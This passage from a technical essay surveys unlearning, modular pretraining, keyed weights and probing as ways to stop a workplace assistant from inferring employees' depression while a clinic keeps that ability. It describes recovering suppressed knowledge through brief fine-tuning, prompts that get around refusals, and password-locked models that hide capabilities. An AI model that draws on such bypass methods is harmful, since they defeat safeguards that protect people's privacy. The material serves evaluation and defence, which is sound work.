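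To test whether a change of context would bring the knowledge back, Ling and colleagues put a harmless MMLU question before each WMDP question. With RA², Zephyr scored 29.6% on biology, compared with 29.3% without the prefix, and 25.3% on cybersecurity, compared with 27.3%. With RMU, the prefix changed scores by at most about a point.

The suppression held when unrelated quiz questions came before the prompt, which is good news for hazardous knowledge. But a clinic's system prompt is also a prefix, and the clinic needs it to change the model's behavior. Nobody had trained the model to respond to the quiz questions, so the result shows only that the suppression doesn't lapse by accident.

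A provider could use unlearning to suppress the inference only under the workplace's system prompt. The forget set would contain messages under that prompt, and the retain set would contain the same messages under the clinic's. Because the system prompt comes before the message, the activations for the message can differ between the two prompts. But the weights would have to keep the capability for use in the clinic, so anyone who could supply the clinic's prompt would get the inference. This would be refusal training with a different loss, much like the Circuit Breakers method in the previous section.

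Peng and colleagues come closest to making unlearning depend on the prompt. They used TOFU, a benchmark of profiles of invented authors. Because these people don't exist, information about them gets into a model's weights only through fine-tuning on the profiles. The researchers had the model unlearn 5% of the profiles, then asked about them with and without the answer in the prompt. Ideally, the model would answer correctly only when the prompt contained the answer.

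All six methods they tried made the models worse at using the supplied answer. RMU did worst. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and Gemma 2B scored 0.00 even with the correct answer in front of it. Peng and colleagues then added a third term to the objective:

L = −λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + λ_c · C

C is the average KL divergence between the new model and the original on questions that come with the forgotten fact. It penalises the new model for treating a supplied fact differently from the original. Adding this term raised Gemma's score on questions with the fact supplied from 0.00 to 0.99, while its score from memory rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Qwen3 8B's score with the fact supplied rose from 0.05 to 0.97. With NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, the term weakened forgetting more, though still only slightly. Gemma's score from memory rose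 from 0.19 to 0.25.

The result resembles a setting-dependent restriction in that the same weights give an answer under one prompt and withhold it under another. But in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the prompt that gets an answer contains the missing fact, and the model only has to read it or, at most, piece it together from clues. In trait inference, the evidence is always in the prompt, because it is the employee's own message. A method that preserves the model's ability to use information in the prompt would therefore tend to preserve the inference that the employer's rule forbids.

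A provider might instead remove what the model knows about the signs of depression and let the clinic's prompt supply a list of them. But the employer could paste in the same list from any health website.

The third term could still help when an employee says she has depression and wants her leave request to mention it. A provider that tried to unlearn the inference would need something like this term so that the assistant could still repeat what she wrote. The provider would also need to test the term on real messages, since Peng and colleagues used mainly invented profiles and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their scores fell when the supplied fact appeared within longer or contradictory text.

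### Removed or only suppressed?

Das and Roy used a relearning test to measure how easily brief fine-tuning could restore what LOCUS had removed. They fine-tuned an adapter for the altered Qwen3 on 100 biology examples. After 25 training steps, its WMDP biology score had risen from 37.8% to 44.5%. A version altered by gradient ascent had reached 61.0% by the same point, close to the original 64.8%. After 100 steps, the LOCUS version had reached 58.4%, regaining about three-quarters of its loss. Das and Roy say their method delays recovery but doesn't prevent it.

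Results like these have led to a dispute about the word "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use it only for deleting the influence of specific training data. Suppose a provider trained a model on data D and now has to remove a subset F. By their definition, the provider has unlearned F if the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F:

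distance(altered model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

Here τ is a small tolerance that the provider states in advance. Most studies don't make this comparison. They check whether the model still gives the answers it was supposed to forget, and a model can pass by refusing or writing gibberish. Yoon and colleagues therefore say WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, and they classify RMU as a method that obscures the model's internal representations.

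Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If the model later refuses those problems, it may seem to have forgotten them, but it still applies the general skill it learned from them to new problems. They call this skill a derived capability. Trait inference looks like an extreme case. It probably comes from a large share of everything people have written about themselves and each other, so there is no subset F that developers could delete and still have a useful language model. By the strict definition, unlearning emotion inference is therefore impossible.

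The best reply is that a retrained model is often the wrong standard. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that for many uses the main risk is disclosure, and that suppressing an answer is then a legitimate and often sufficient goal. They also accept that a retrained model might still give the unwanted answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. If a provider deleted every medical text about depression and retrained, the model could still learn from novels and letters how unhappy people write. The retrained model would meet the definition of unlearning but wouldn't help an employer that wants to keep its managers from learning who is depressed.

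This reply is convincing about the goal, but the evidence is still weak. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which rewording a question, a little fine-tuning or merely compressing the weights brought back supposedly forgotten material. Some methods do better, and Ling and colleagues' version of Zephyr kept its low WMDP scores after compression. A model could also still use suppressed material without stating it. A provider can reasonably aim for suppression, but it should call it that and report which attempts to undo it have failed. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use came with a qualifier and a stated guarantee. A buyer would learn far more from a phrase such as "suppressed in direct questions, with three-quarters recovered after 100 steps of fine-tuning" than from the word alone.

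### A restricted model beside the original

Unlearning can provide a second model. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a provider give ordinary users the altered model and approved users, such as virologists, the original. Similarly, the clinic could keep the original model while the employer gets one that is worse at inferring depression. The setting signal would determine only which model receives a request, as with the separate endpoints described earlier. A manager might still find a prompt that brings out whatever ability the altered model retains.

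Producing the extra model needn't take much computing. Das and Roy's whole procedure took about 33 minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3 8B, though a frontier model would take much longer. The provider would also have to repeat the procedure and the tests after each update. The main obstacle is that nobody has yet shown that a model can unlearn trait inference without becoming clumsy with people in distress.

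If a provider used the unlearned model in some settings and the original in others, it might not need to store two complete models. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so the serving system could keep both versions of those layers and load the one each setting requires.

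## Putting the capability in parameters that can be switched off

The unlearning methods above look for a capability in a finished model and try to suppress it. A provider that has yet to train its model can instead add a separate group of parameters and arrange the training so that the capability collects there. The serving system then runs those parameters for the clinic and skips them for the employer.

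The standard of comparison is data filtering, which leaves the relevant text out of the training data. A model trained without virology papers has little knowledge of virology for anyone to recover. But filtering produces a model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a provider that needed five different sets would have to train five models, which would be far too expensive at frontier scale.

### How GRAM trains a removable module

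Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get those five models from a single training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), modifies the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each Transformer layer contains a large block of neurons that processes the activations for one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds smaller modules beside it, one for each kind of text that the provider may want to restrict. The output of the block becomes a sum:

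output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Here h stands for the activations entering the block. The core always runs, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

Training text arrives in batches, each labelled by subject. For every parameter, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change that parameter to lower the loss. GRAM uses the label to decide which parameters run and which of them receive their gradients:

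| Batch | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| **General text** | The core, sometimes with one module chosen at random | Everything that ran |
| **Virology text** | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core only sometimes |

As a result, much of what the model learns from virology papers collects in the virology module. The serving system can remove that knowledge by setting the module's m to 0, or the provider can delete the module's weights. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules switched on or off.

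Both uses of "sometimes" in the table involve a trade-off. Letting the core learn from virology batches improves the model, but more virology knowledge then remains when the module is off. Adding random modules to general batches keeps the core useful whichever modules are on, but when Roland and colleagues added one to every general batch, the core came to depend on them and performed worse alone. Their main experiment used moderate settings, with the core learning from half of the restricted batches and a random module added to a fifth of the general ones.

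### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well each model predicts unseen text, and they convert the resulting loss into a compute ratio. The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needs to reach this model's loss) / (training steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss)

To find the number of steps, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the training step and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. A ratio of 1 on virology means a model predicts virology papers as well as the finished baseline does, and 0.5 means it predicts them as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

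Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half the capability is gone. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, a model with that ratio would have a loss only about 7% higher than the baseline's. The ratio also doesn't directly measure performance on tasks such as answering questions or assessing a patient.

### Retention, removal and recovery

The first experiment used children's stories sorted by topic. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when its "alien encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

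For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up 1% of the data. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 rounds.

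| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| **GRAM** (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| **Filtered model plus adapters** | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **MaxEnt**, an unlearning method | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt seems to remove the most capability before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning restores most of it. GRAM resists fine-tuning nearly as well as filtering does, and so does the simpler approach of training a filtered model and then adding an adapter for each restricted subject. GRAM did better than the adapters when all four subjects were switched on at once, with a ratio of 0.90 on general text against 0.76 for the adapters.

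The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. A subject is harder to switch off when it overlaps with the core's data. A model can probably learn a lot about cybersecurity from general writing on computers, whereas Lisp looks unlike most other code.

Removal worked better in larger models. The researchers trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and kept only virology on. The ratio for the other three subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest. Fine-tuning fully restored the smallest model's ratio, to 1.09, but raised the largest model's only to 0.45. A filtered model of the largest size had almost identical results (0.42 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after). On general text, the largest model's ratio was still 0.96.

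The largest model's ratio for virology was 1.51, which Roland and colleagues treat as an anomaly. They had trained the smaller models on extra virology text to make up for a weakness in how that training combined gradients. They fixed the weakness for the largest model but kept the extra text.

The trend with model size is uncertain, partly because the largest models had only one training run each. The fine-tuning set also stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold, which made the simulated attacker relatively weaker. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than smaller ones. For an employer's assistant, the absolute level matters most, because a model that can still guess an employee's condition exposes her even if an unrestricted model would guess it more reliably.

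Five billion parameters is also small by current standards. Anthropic, which makes Claude and collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that no Claude model uses GRAM. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since applied gradient routing after pretraining, using removable adapters and imperfect labels, to models of up to 32 billion parameters.

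### Choosing the experts before the router does

Some large models run only part of their network for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few it scores highest. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) uses this design to add capabilities that only some requests can reach.

The system keeps an existing model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, frozen and adds 16 private experts to each of two layers. Trusted metadata about the setting, which users cannot edit, determines which pool of experts a request may use. In those two layers, the system adds −∞ to the score of every expert outside that pool before the router chooses, so an authorised request uses only the private experts and any other request uses only the original ones. The system denies access if the metadata is missing or malformed,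 for example if it contains the word "true" as text instead of the logical value.

Huang and Singh separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Non-participation:** when the system denies access, no private expert runs.
- **Training isolation:** training changes only the private experts and leaves the original model exactly as it was.
- **Usefulness:** the private experts improve results on a particular test, measured as the average score with access minus the average score of the original model.

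Sixty-four scenarios tested the first claim. In these, users imitated administrators, metadata was damaged, or allowed and denied requests shared a batch. The scenarios produced 96 denied events, and no private expert ran in any of them. Records from separate monitors attached to the experts matched the routing logs.

A conventional adapter with an on-off switch failed the same test. It still ran 1,225 times during denied requests, about 0.04% of its count during allowed ones. The fault may be specific to that implementation, but a provider that plans to turn adapters on or off depending on the setting where the model is used should check that turning one off stops it from running.

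The second claim also held. The original weights were unchanged after three separate training runs. The results for the third were mixed:

| Test | Original model | With private experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3**, tool use similar to the training data | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| **Qwen3**, a new tool-use test | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| **Qwen3**, a sealed test with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V2-Lite**, tool use similar to the training data | 9.0% | 36.0% |

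The gain in the first row comes from only five of the 100 tasks. For the sealed test, Huang and Singh fixed their analysis in advance and opened the 160 cases once. The private experts solved three cases that the original model failed, but failed four that the original model solved. On this test, the lock worked perfectly, but the experts it protected were no better than the original model.

To save time, a serving system often caches the results of processing a conversation and reuses them for the next request. In the occupational health service described earlier, if the nurse's request ran with the private experts on, a manager's request that reused the cache could benefit from them even with the experts off. Huang and Singh label each cache with the permission it was made under and refuse to reuse it under another.

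### Keyed weights and scrambled activations

A provider can delete GRAM's module before publishing a model's weights, but then a clinic that downloads the model cannot have the capability either. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) publish one set of weights that works in two arrangements. The public arrangement is the default. To produce the other arrangement, a secret key lists pairs of neurons and attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens) to swap between layers. The swaps move about 5% of the parameters without changing their values.

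Pretraining on public text prepares the model to run in both arrangements. It updates the movable parameters only when the model runs in the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other parameters. The keyed pass need not happen at every step, and running it on one step in 20 adds about 5% to pretraining compute. A second stage trains the movable parameters on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a KL penalty that keeps the public arrangement's predictions close to what they were before.

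A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and could recite them only with the key. Recall stayed near zero until someone had more than 90% of the key. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies, and it recovered none of the other half.

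That last result may not carry over to trait inference. Examples of how some depressed people write help a model recognise others, whereas knowing one invented person's salary does not help it guess another's. An employer could therefore teach the public arrangement the skill afresh by fine-tuning it on such examples, without finding the key. The provider also cannot withdraw a leaked key from someone who has already downloaded the weights. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and a simple analysis of the weights partly revealed which ones the key moves.

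*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) puts the lock at the end of the network, just before the activations become word probabilities. Without a valid key, a transformation scrambles the activations by reordering them, flipping their signs and reflecting them. In actual use, a request without a valid key gets a fixed "block" message instead of a generated answer. In tests with separate keys for general, coding and maths requests, the right key unlocked 91% to 96% of prompts and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. The lock made generation about 40% slower, and most of the tests had only 20 examples.

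K-OTG controls who can use the model, not what the model infers. A personnel assistant would need a key even to draft a leave request, and with that key it would run on the same weights as the clinic's assistant. Khan also assumes that nobody can remove the lock from the serving software. Yan (2026) proposes another key-based lock in *SpanKey* but concedes that it fails against someone who has the weights and a little labelled data.

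| Method | What the setting changes | What still runs for an employer | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GRAM** | Which modules run | The core, which may have learned some of the capability | 5 billion parameters |
| **Private experts** | Which pool of experts the router can choose from | The whole original model | 30 billion |
| **Keyed weights** | How about 5% of the weights are arranged | The same weights in their public arrangement | 650 million |
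| **K-OTG** | Whether the final activations are readable | Nothing without a key, everything with one | 3 billion |

Of the four, GRAM comes closest to what the employer needs, because it is designed to keep the capability out of the shared network from the start.

### Labelling text for emotion

Roland and colleagues could label their data by its source, since the virology papers came from a life-sciences archive and Lisp code is easy to recognise. No archive holds the text from which a model learns to infer emotion, because that text is scattered through writing that is mostly about something else.

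A provider could start by labelling text about mental health, such as medical articles and support forums, but text about a subject isn't necessarily the text that teaches a capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of filtering individual tokens out of training data, acknowledges that its classifier selects tokens for knowledge related to a dangerous capability, when ideally it would select those that directly improve the capability. For inferring emotion, these could be very different sets of tokens. An encyclopedia article on depression would go to the module, while a novel in which a character stops answering the phone would go to the core and help teach it to infer emotions.

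A broader label would cause the opposite problem. If every passage that reveals someone's feelings went to the module, the module would hold much of what the model needs for ordinary conversation, and the core would converse poorly without it. The restricted text in Roland and colleagues' experiments never exceeded 20% of the data, even with the children's stories, and emotional content may well make up a larger share of ordinary text.

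The stories also suggest that a capability is harder to remove when its topic is spread widely. With every module off, the compute ratio was 0.69 for alien encounters but 0.90 for "bygone eras". A model trained without any of the bygone-era stories also scored 0.90, so GRAM was not at fault. The other topics had evidently taught that model most of what it needed. Emotion is probably spread widely too, more like bygone eras than like aliens or Lisp.

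GRAM's one advantage here is that it copes with missing labels. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the data. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text, and its ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM ran and updated every module on the unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60, although fine-tuning raised this to 0.76. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, whether or not that text is labelled.

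If that holds for emotion, a provider might label only the obvious passages and let the module absorb the rest. But the experiment hid labels regardless of how obvious the text was. The unlabelled passages about emotion would mostly be subtle, like a remark about waking at four, and an employer's rule has to cover those. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among their open questions.

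### What a switched-off module proves

A log can prove that a module did not run, but not that the rest of the network is unable to make the inference. Huang and Singh say this about their own method.

A provider could train private experts to estimate the severity of depression, as Tieleman and colleagues did with a whole model, and add them to an existing assistant. The clinic would get the better estimates, while the employer would get the original assistant, which could probably already detect depression fairly well from detailed messages. The private experts would therefore restrict only the improvement. That may still be worth doing, because a severity score looks more authoritative than a chatbot's guess and a manager might rely on it more.

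With GRAM, the core might lack more of the capability, but the assistant still needs some of it to follow the employer's rule. Roland and colleagues found that m can also take values between 0 and 1, and that the capability rises steadily with m. An employer could therefore run the module at low strength. But this would weaken the inference for every purpose, and the rule allows the inference for tone while forbidding it for shortlists.

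### An experiment on trait inference

There seems to be no published test of GRAM, or of the other three methods, on emotion or health. The cheapest useful experiment would be to train two models without GRAM, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the emotion-labelled passages removed, and compare how well they infer depression. If the filtered model did almost as well, that would suggest models can learn to infer depression from the remaining text. GRAM mainly imitates filtering, so it would then be unlikely to succeed with that label.

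Most of the work would be in labeling the text. One version could mark passages about emotion and mental health. Another could mark passages from which a careful reader would infer something unstated about a person's state of mind. A language model could do the marking, with people checking a sample. A third version should mark the same amount of text at random, to show how much of any effect comes from training on less text.

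If filtering worked with one of these labels, the researchers could train a GRAM model with an emotion module. The model would need to be large enough that an ordinary model of the same size could infer depression, probably several billion parameters. Every model should then get the same training as an assistant, because this stage includes many sympathetic replies and could teach the core what the module was supposed to hold. The researchers could train one version with those examples routed to the module and another without routing, to see whether routing makes a difference.

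The test messages should come from people who have completed a depression questionnaire, so that the correct answer does not depend on another model's guess. They should resemble office email, with remarks about sleep and missed deadlines and few explicit symptoms. The main measure could be how often the model gives the higher score to a writer above the clinical threshold than to one below it, where guessing would be right half the time. Other tests would check for damage:

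| Test | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| **Inferring depression** from messages that don't mention it | As good as the ordinary model | As poor as the filtered model |
| **Inferring home town** from the same messages | As good as the ordinary model | Unchanged |
| **Summarising** the late figures and the request for cover | As good as the ordinary model | Unchanged |
| **Repeating a condition** that the employee has stated | As good as the ordinary model | Unchanged |
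| **Replying** to a request for bereavement leave | As good as the ordinary model | Still tactful, according to human judges |
| **Responding to a mention of suicide** | As good as the ordinary model | Unchanged |

The method seems most likely to fail on the last two rows. If those results got much worse with the module off, the employer would have to choose between an assistant that can infer depression and one that cannot respond properly to people in distress.

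Finally, the researchers should fine-tune the filtered model and the GRAM model, with its module switched off, on the same few hundred labelled messages. If the GRAM model is much quicker than the filtered model at learning to infer depression, its core probably already had part of the capability.

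## Testing whether the capability is still there

Before testing a model for a hidden capability, a tester needs to know what the provider has claimed. Suppose the clinic and the employer use the same weights, and refusal training stops the employer's personnel assistant from naming depression. Finding the capability in those weights does not show that the restriction has failed, because the clinic needs that capability. The restriction fails only if the assistant breaks the workplace rule when it receives the workplace signal.

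Suppose the provider sells the employer a separate model and says the model cannot infer depression, because unlearning has removed the capability or the provider has deleted the module that held it. If an afternoon of fine-tuning makes this model good at inferring depression, and a model that never had the capability learns little from the same examples, the provider's claim is false.

How hard the tester should try to elicit the capability depends on what the employer can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well, and a prompt that supplies the capability itself is not reasonable. For example, a model that translates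 French only when the prompt includes a French–English dictionary doesn't possess the ability to translate. Similarly, a personnel assistant that recognises depression only after a manager pastes in a full diagnostic guide may have had little of the capability before.

That definition suits an employer that can only type prompts. If the employer can also fine-tune the model or download its weights, the tester has to try fine-tuning too.

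### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

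Real models have thousands of activations per token, but three are enough for an example. Suppose training has given a depression probe the weights w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and the constant b = 0.1. An employee's message produces the activations h = (2, −1, 0.5). The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) gives a probability of depression of about 73%. A message with the activations (−1, 0, 1) gives a total of −1.1 and a probability of about 25%.

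To train the probe, the tester needs messages from people whose condition is known. The tester runs each message through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs fit the known conditions. The model's own weights stay fixed. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on messages not used in training.

Testers usually keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to detect depression by itself. The activations must preserve most of what the employee wrote for the model to summarise it, so a powerful probe could infer the diagnosis from them even if the model never did. A linear probe is less likely to do this, but it still can.

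### Reading answers that a model refuses to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) examined how much refusal training changes a model internally, beyond changing what it says. They asked three small open models (two from Google's Gemma 2 family, and Yi 6B Chat) for numerical estimates about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Many of the questions invited stereotypes or had no reliable answer, and the models refused 63% of the time on average.

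The researchers then used prompts that get around refusals, and recorded the numbers the models gave. Separately, they gave each model a harmless sentence that only named the country, occupation or person, and recorded the activations for its last token. From these activations, a linear probe had to predict the number that the model had given under the other prompt. Because the target was a number, they used a regression:

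w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, y holds the model's answers, and λ discourages large weights. (I is the identity matrix.)

For occupations, the predictions for the larger Gemma model typically correlated with its answers at about 0.7, and sometimes at above 0.9. Results were best on average for countries. The two smaller models did much worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. These figures come from whichever layer did best, which probably makes them slightly too high.

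The probes were much less successful for political leaders and invented people. The models' answers may have varied too much from prompt to prompt, or the models may have had no settled estimate to find. The invented people are the closest comparison to trait inference, because the models had to say something about individuals they had never encountered. But the models had only a name, whereas a personnel assistant has the employee's own words.

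Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow some instructions and refuse others. Some of these probes worked almost as well on the finished models, which suggests that refusal training left the relevant activations largely unchanged. This fits the other evidence that such training mainly suppresses answers.

The main objection is that predicting an answer from activations doesn't prove that the model has already formed it. The activations for a country's name probably reflect its wealth, region and climate. A probe trained on a hundred or more countries could learn to combine these ordinary facts into a good estimate of something else, even if the model had never formed that estimate itself. The base-model result doesn't rule this out, since the ordinary facts would survive refusal training too. When the researchers took activations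 from the refusal-avoiding prompts, the correlations usually rose, so the models may have been forming part of each answer in response to the prompt.

Shrivastava and Holtzman partly address this by having the models compare pairs of countries or occupations. The rankings often agreed with the probes' predictions, with correlations above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations. This makes it more likely that the probes had found something the models use. But they again had to get around refusals to obtain the comparisons, so they did not show that the estimates affect ordinary answers.

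### Chen and colleagues' probes of user traits

The best-known evidence that chatbots form a picture of their users comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show people, during a conversation, what a chatbot had inferred about them. They used an open model, Llama 2 Chat 13B, and focused on four traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

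Real conversations with reliable labels were hard to find, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat to generate 13,900 of them. They prompted the models to write conversations that reflected a specific user trait, such as being male. After the user's last message, the researchers added the beginning of a reply, "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations for the last token of that text. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

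The added words could have prompted the model to make an inference it otherwise wouldn't have. A second set of probes avoided this problem by reading the activations at the end of the user's own message, and they were still right 91% to 96% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

They also used the second set of probes to change the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations made the model answer as if the user were, for example, older or richer. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the versions of the user for 93% to 100% of the test questions. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status. The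 next section covers whether the model's own inferences also affect its answers in normal use, when nobody shifts the activations.

### How much the words alone give away

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalysed these probes, along with three other well-known sets. Garg argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, without using the model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe can show that the model has added something only if it scores within that gap:

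share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

To find the floor for Chen and colleagues' traits, Garg trained classifiers on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in the same invented conversations. The table's last two columns give the probes' accuracy with and without the added beginning of a reply.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Words alone | Probe after added words | Probe at end of user's message |
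|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| **Gender** | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| **Education** | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| **Socioeconomic status** | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The words alone did about as well as the probes. The gap was largest for gender, where it was about a quarter of the headroom, (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92). Even this figure is uncertain, because Garg had to assume that a perfect score was possible, and the headroom is so small that a one-point change in either score would alter the result a lot.

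The invented conversations explain most of this. Chen and colleagues had asked for conversations that reflected each trait, so the text was full of clues. Some of these clues were probably habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the word classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

Garg doesn't conclude that the model lacks a representation of its user, because the published accuracies can't show whether it has one. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't give the trait away. Some probes pass this kind of test. In another of the reanalysed studies, researchers trained probes to recognise true statements about numbers and then tested them on translations from Spanish to English. The probes scored 97%, while word classifiers trained the same way scored 49%, no better than guessing.

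### The control that a probe of an employee's message needs

Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy should therefore also report the accuracy of a classifier given only the words, using the same labels and the same training and test messages. It also helps to train both on messages from one source and test them on messages from another, so that neither can rely on quirks of the first source.

This control matters even more for trait inference than for stored facts. When a probe detects a memorised fact that isn't in the prompt, the fact came from the model's weights, but the evidence for depression is already in the employee's message. If a word counter can detect depression from that message, a probe on almost any model that can summarise the message should be able to as well.

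Some invented figures show how a tester could use Garg's measure here. Suppose that word classifiers identify which employees are depressed with 70% accuracy and that experienced clinicians reading the same messages reach 85%. A probe on the ordinary model scores 82%, and so recovers (82 − 70) / (85 − 70), or 80%, of the headroom. A probe on the supposedly restricted model scores 72% and recovers 13%. The restricted model's 72% might look alarming by itself, but nearly all of it comes from the words. (The clinicians' score is only an estimate of the ceiling. If a better reader could do more, both shares would be lower.)

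A low probe score wouldn't prove that the restricted model lacks the capability, though. A probe reads the activations the model produces for a particular prompt, and the weights may contain abilities that this prompt doesn't elicit.

### Traits in Reddit comments and exported activations

Two studies from 2026 show that simple classifiers can easily pick up people's traits, and that the results depend heavily on where the tester looks. For *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used more than a million comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. They ran each comment through a small embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers.

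They scored the classifiers by F1, averaged over the groups, and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common group. The average gain was 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four aspects of personality. These gains are smaller than they look because always guessing the same group scores only 0.33 when two groups are equally common. A gain of 0.25 would bring that to about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. They had also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before running the full test, and some comments stated the trait directly.

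Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that larger models may make similar inferences implicitly. This is plausible, but they did not examine a chatbot's activations. Their result is more useful for showing that even a very limited system can detect some traits from everyday writing, so a tester should expect the lowest scores to be above chance.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to summarise hospital notes. They then tested whether a probe could recover the patient's race, as recorded by the hospital, from activations that such a system might store or pass on. The prompt did not include that label. The five groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

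The researchers trained an adapter to make race harder to read from the activations for the last token of the prompt. They trained a small classifier to predict race from those activations while training the adapter to make the classifier fail. Afterwards, a newly trained linear probe was right 20.3% of the time, compared with 23.0% for a version trained only to summarise. But when the researchers averaged the activations over all the prompt tokens, linear probes were still right about 32% of the time. Training the adapter against the averaged activations instead left that figure at 31%.

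A provider that tested only the last token would have wrongly concluded that race was no longer readable. The summaries also contained some information about race. A classifier given only the finished summaries identified the recorded race 29.9% of the time, about as often as one given summaries written by hospital staff.

The improvement was also fragile. With one version of the adapter, race could be read only at close to chance accuracy after 1,200 training steps, but it had become easier to read again by step 2,000. Instructing the model to be neutral about demographics made no real difference, as a linear probe on the last token was still right 23.4% of the time. For the personnel assistant, this suggests that a line in the system prompt may change what the assistant writes while leaving the evidence of depression just as readable in its activations. The workplace rule proposed earlier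 takes this possibility into account.

### Relearning facts

A relearning test uses brief fine-tuning, as Das and Roy tried on LOCUS, to look for a capability in the weights instead of the activations. Because fine-tuning also teaches the model, a tester who sees improvement has to work out whether the training uncovered an old ability or created a new one.

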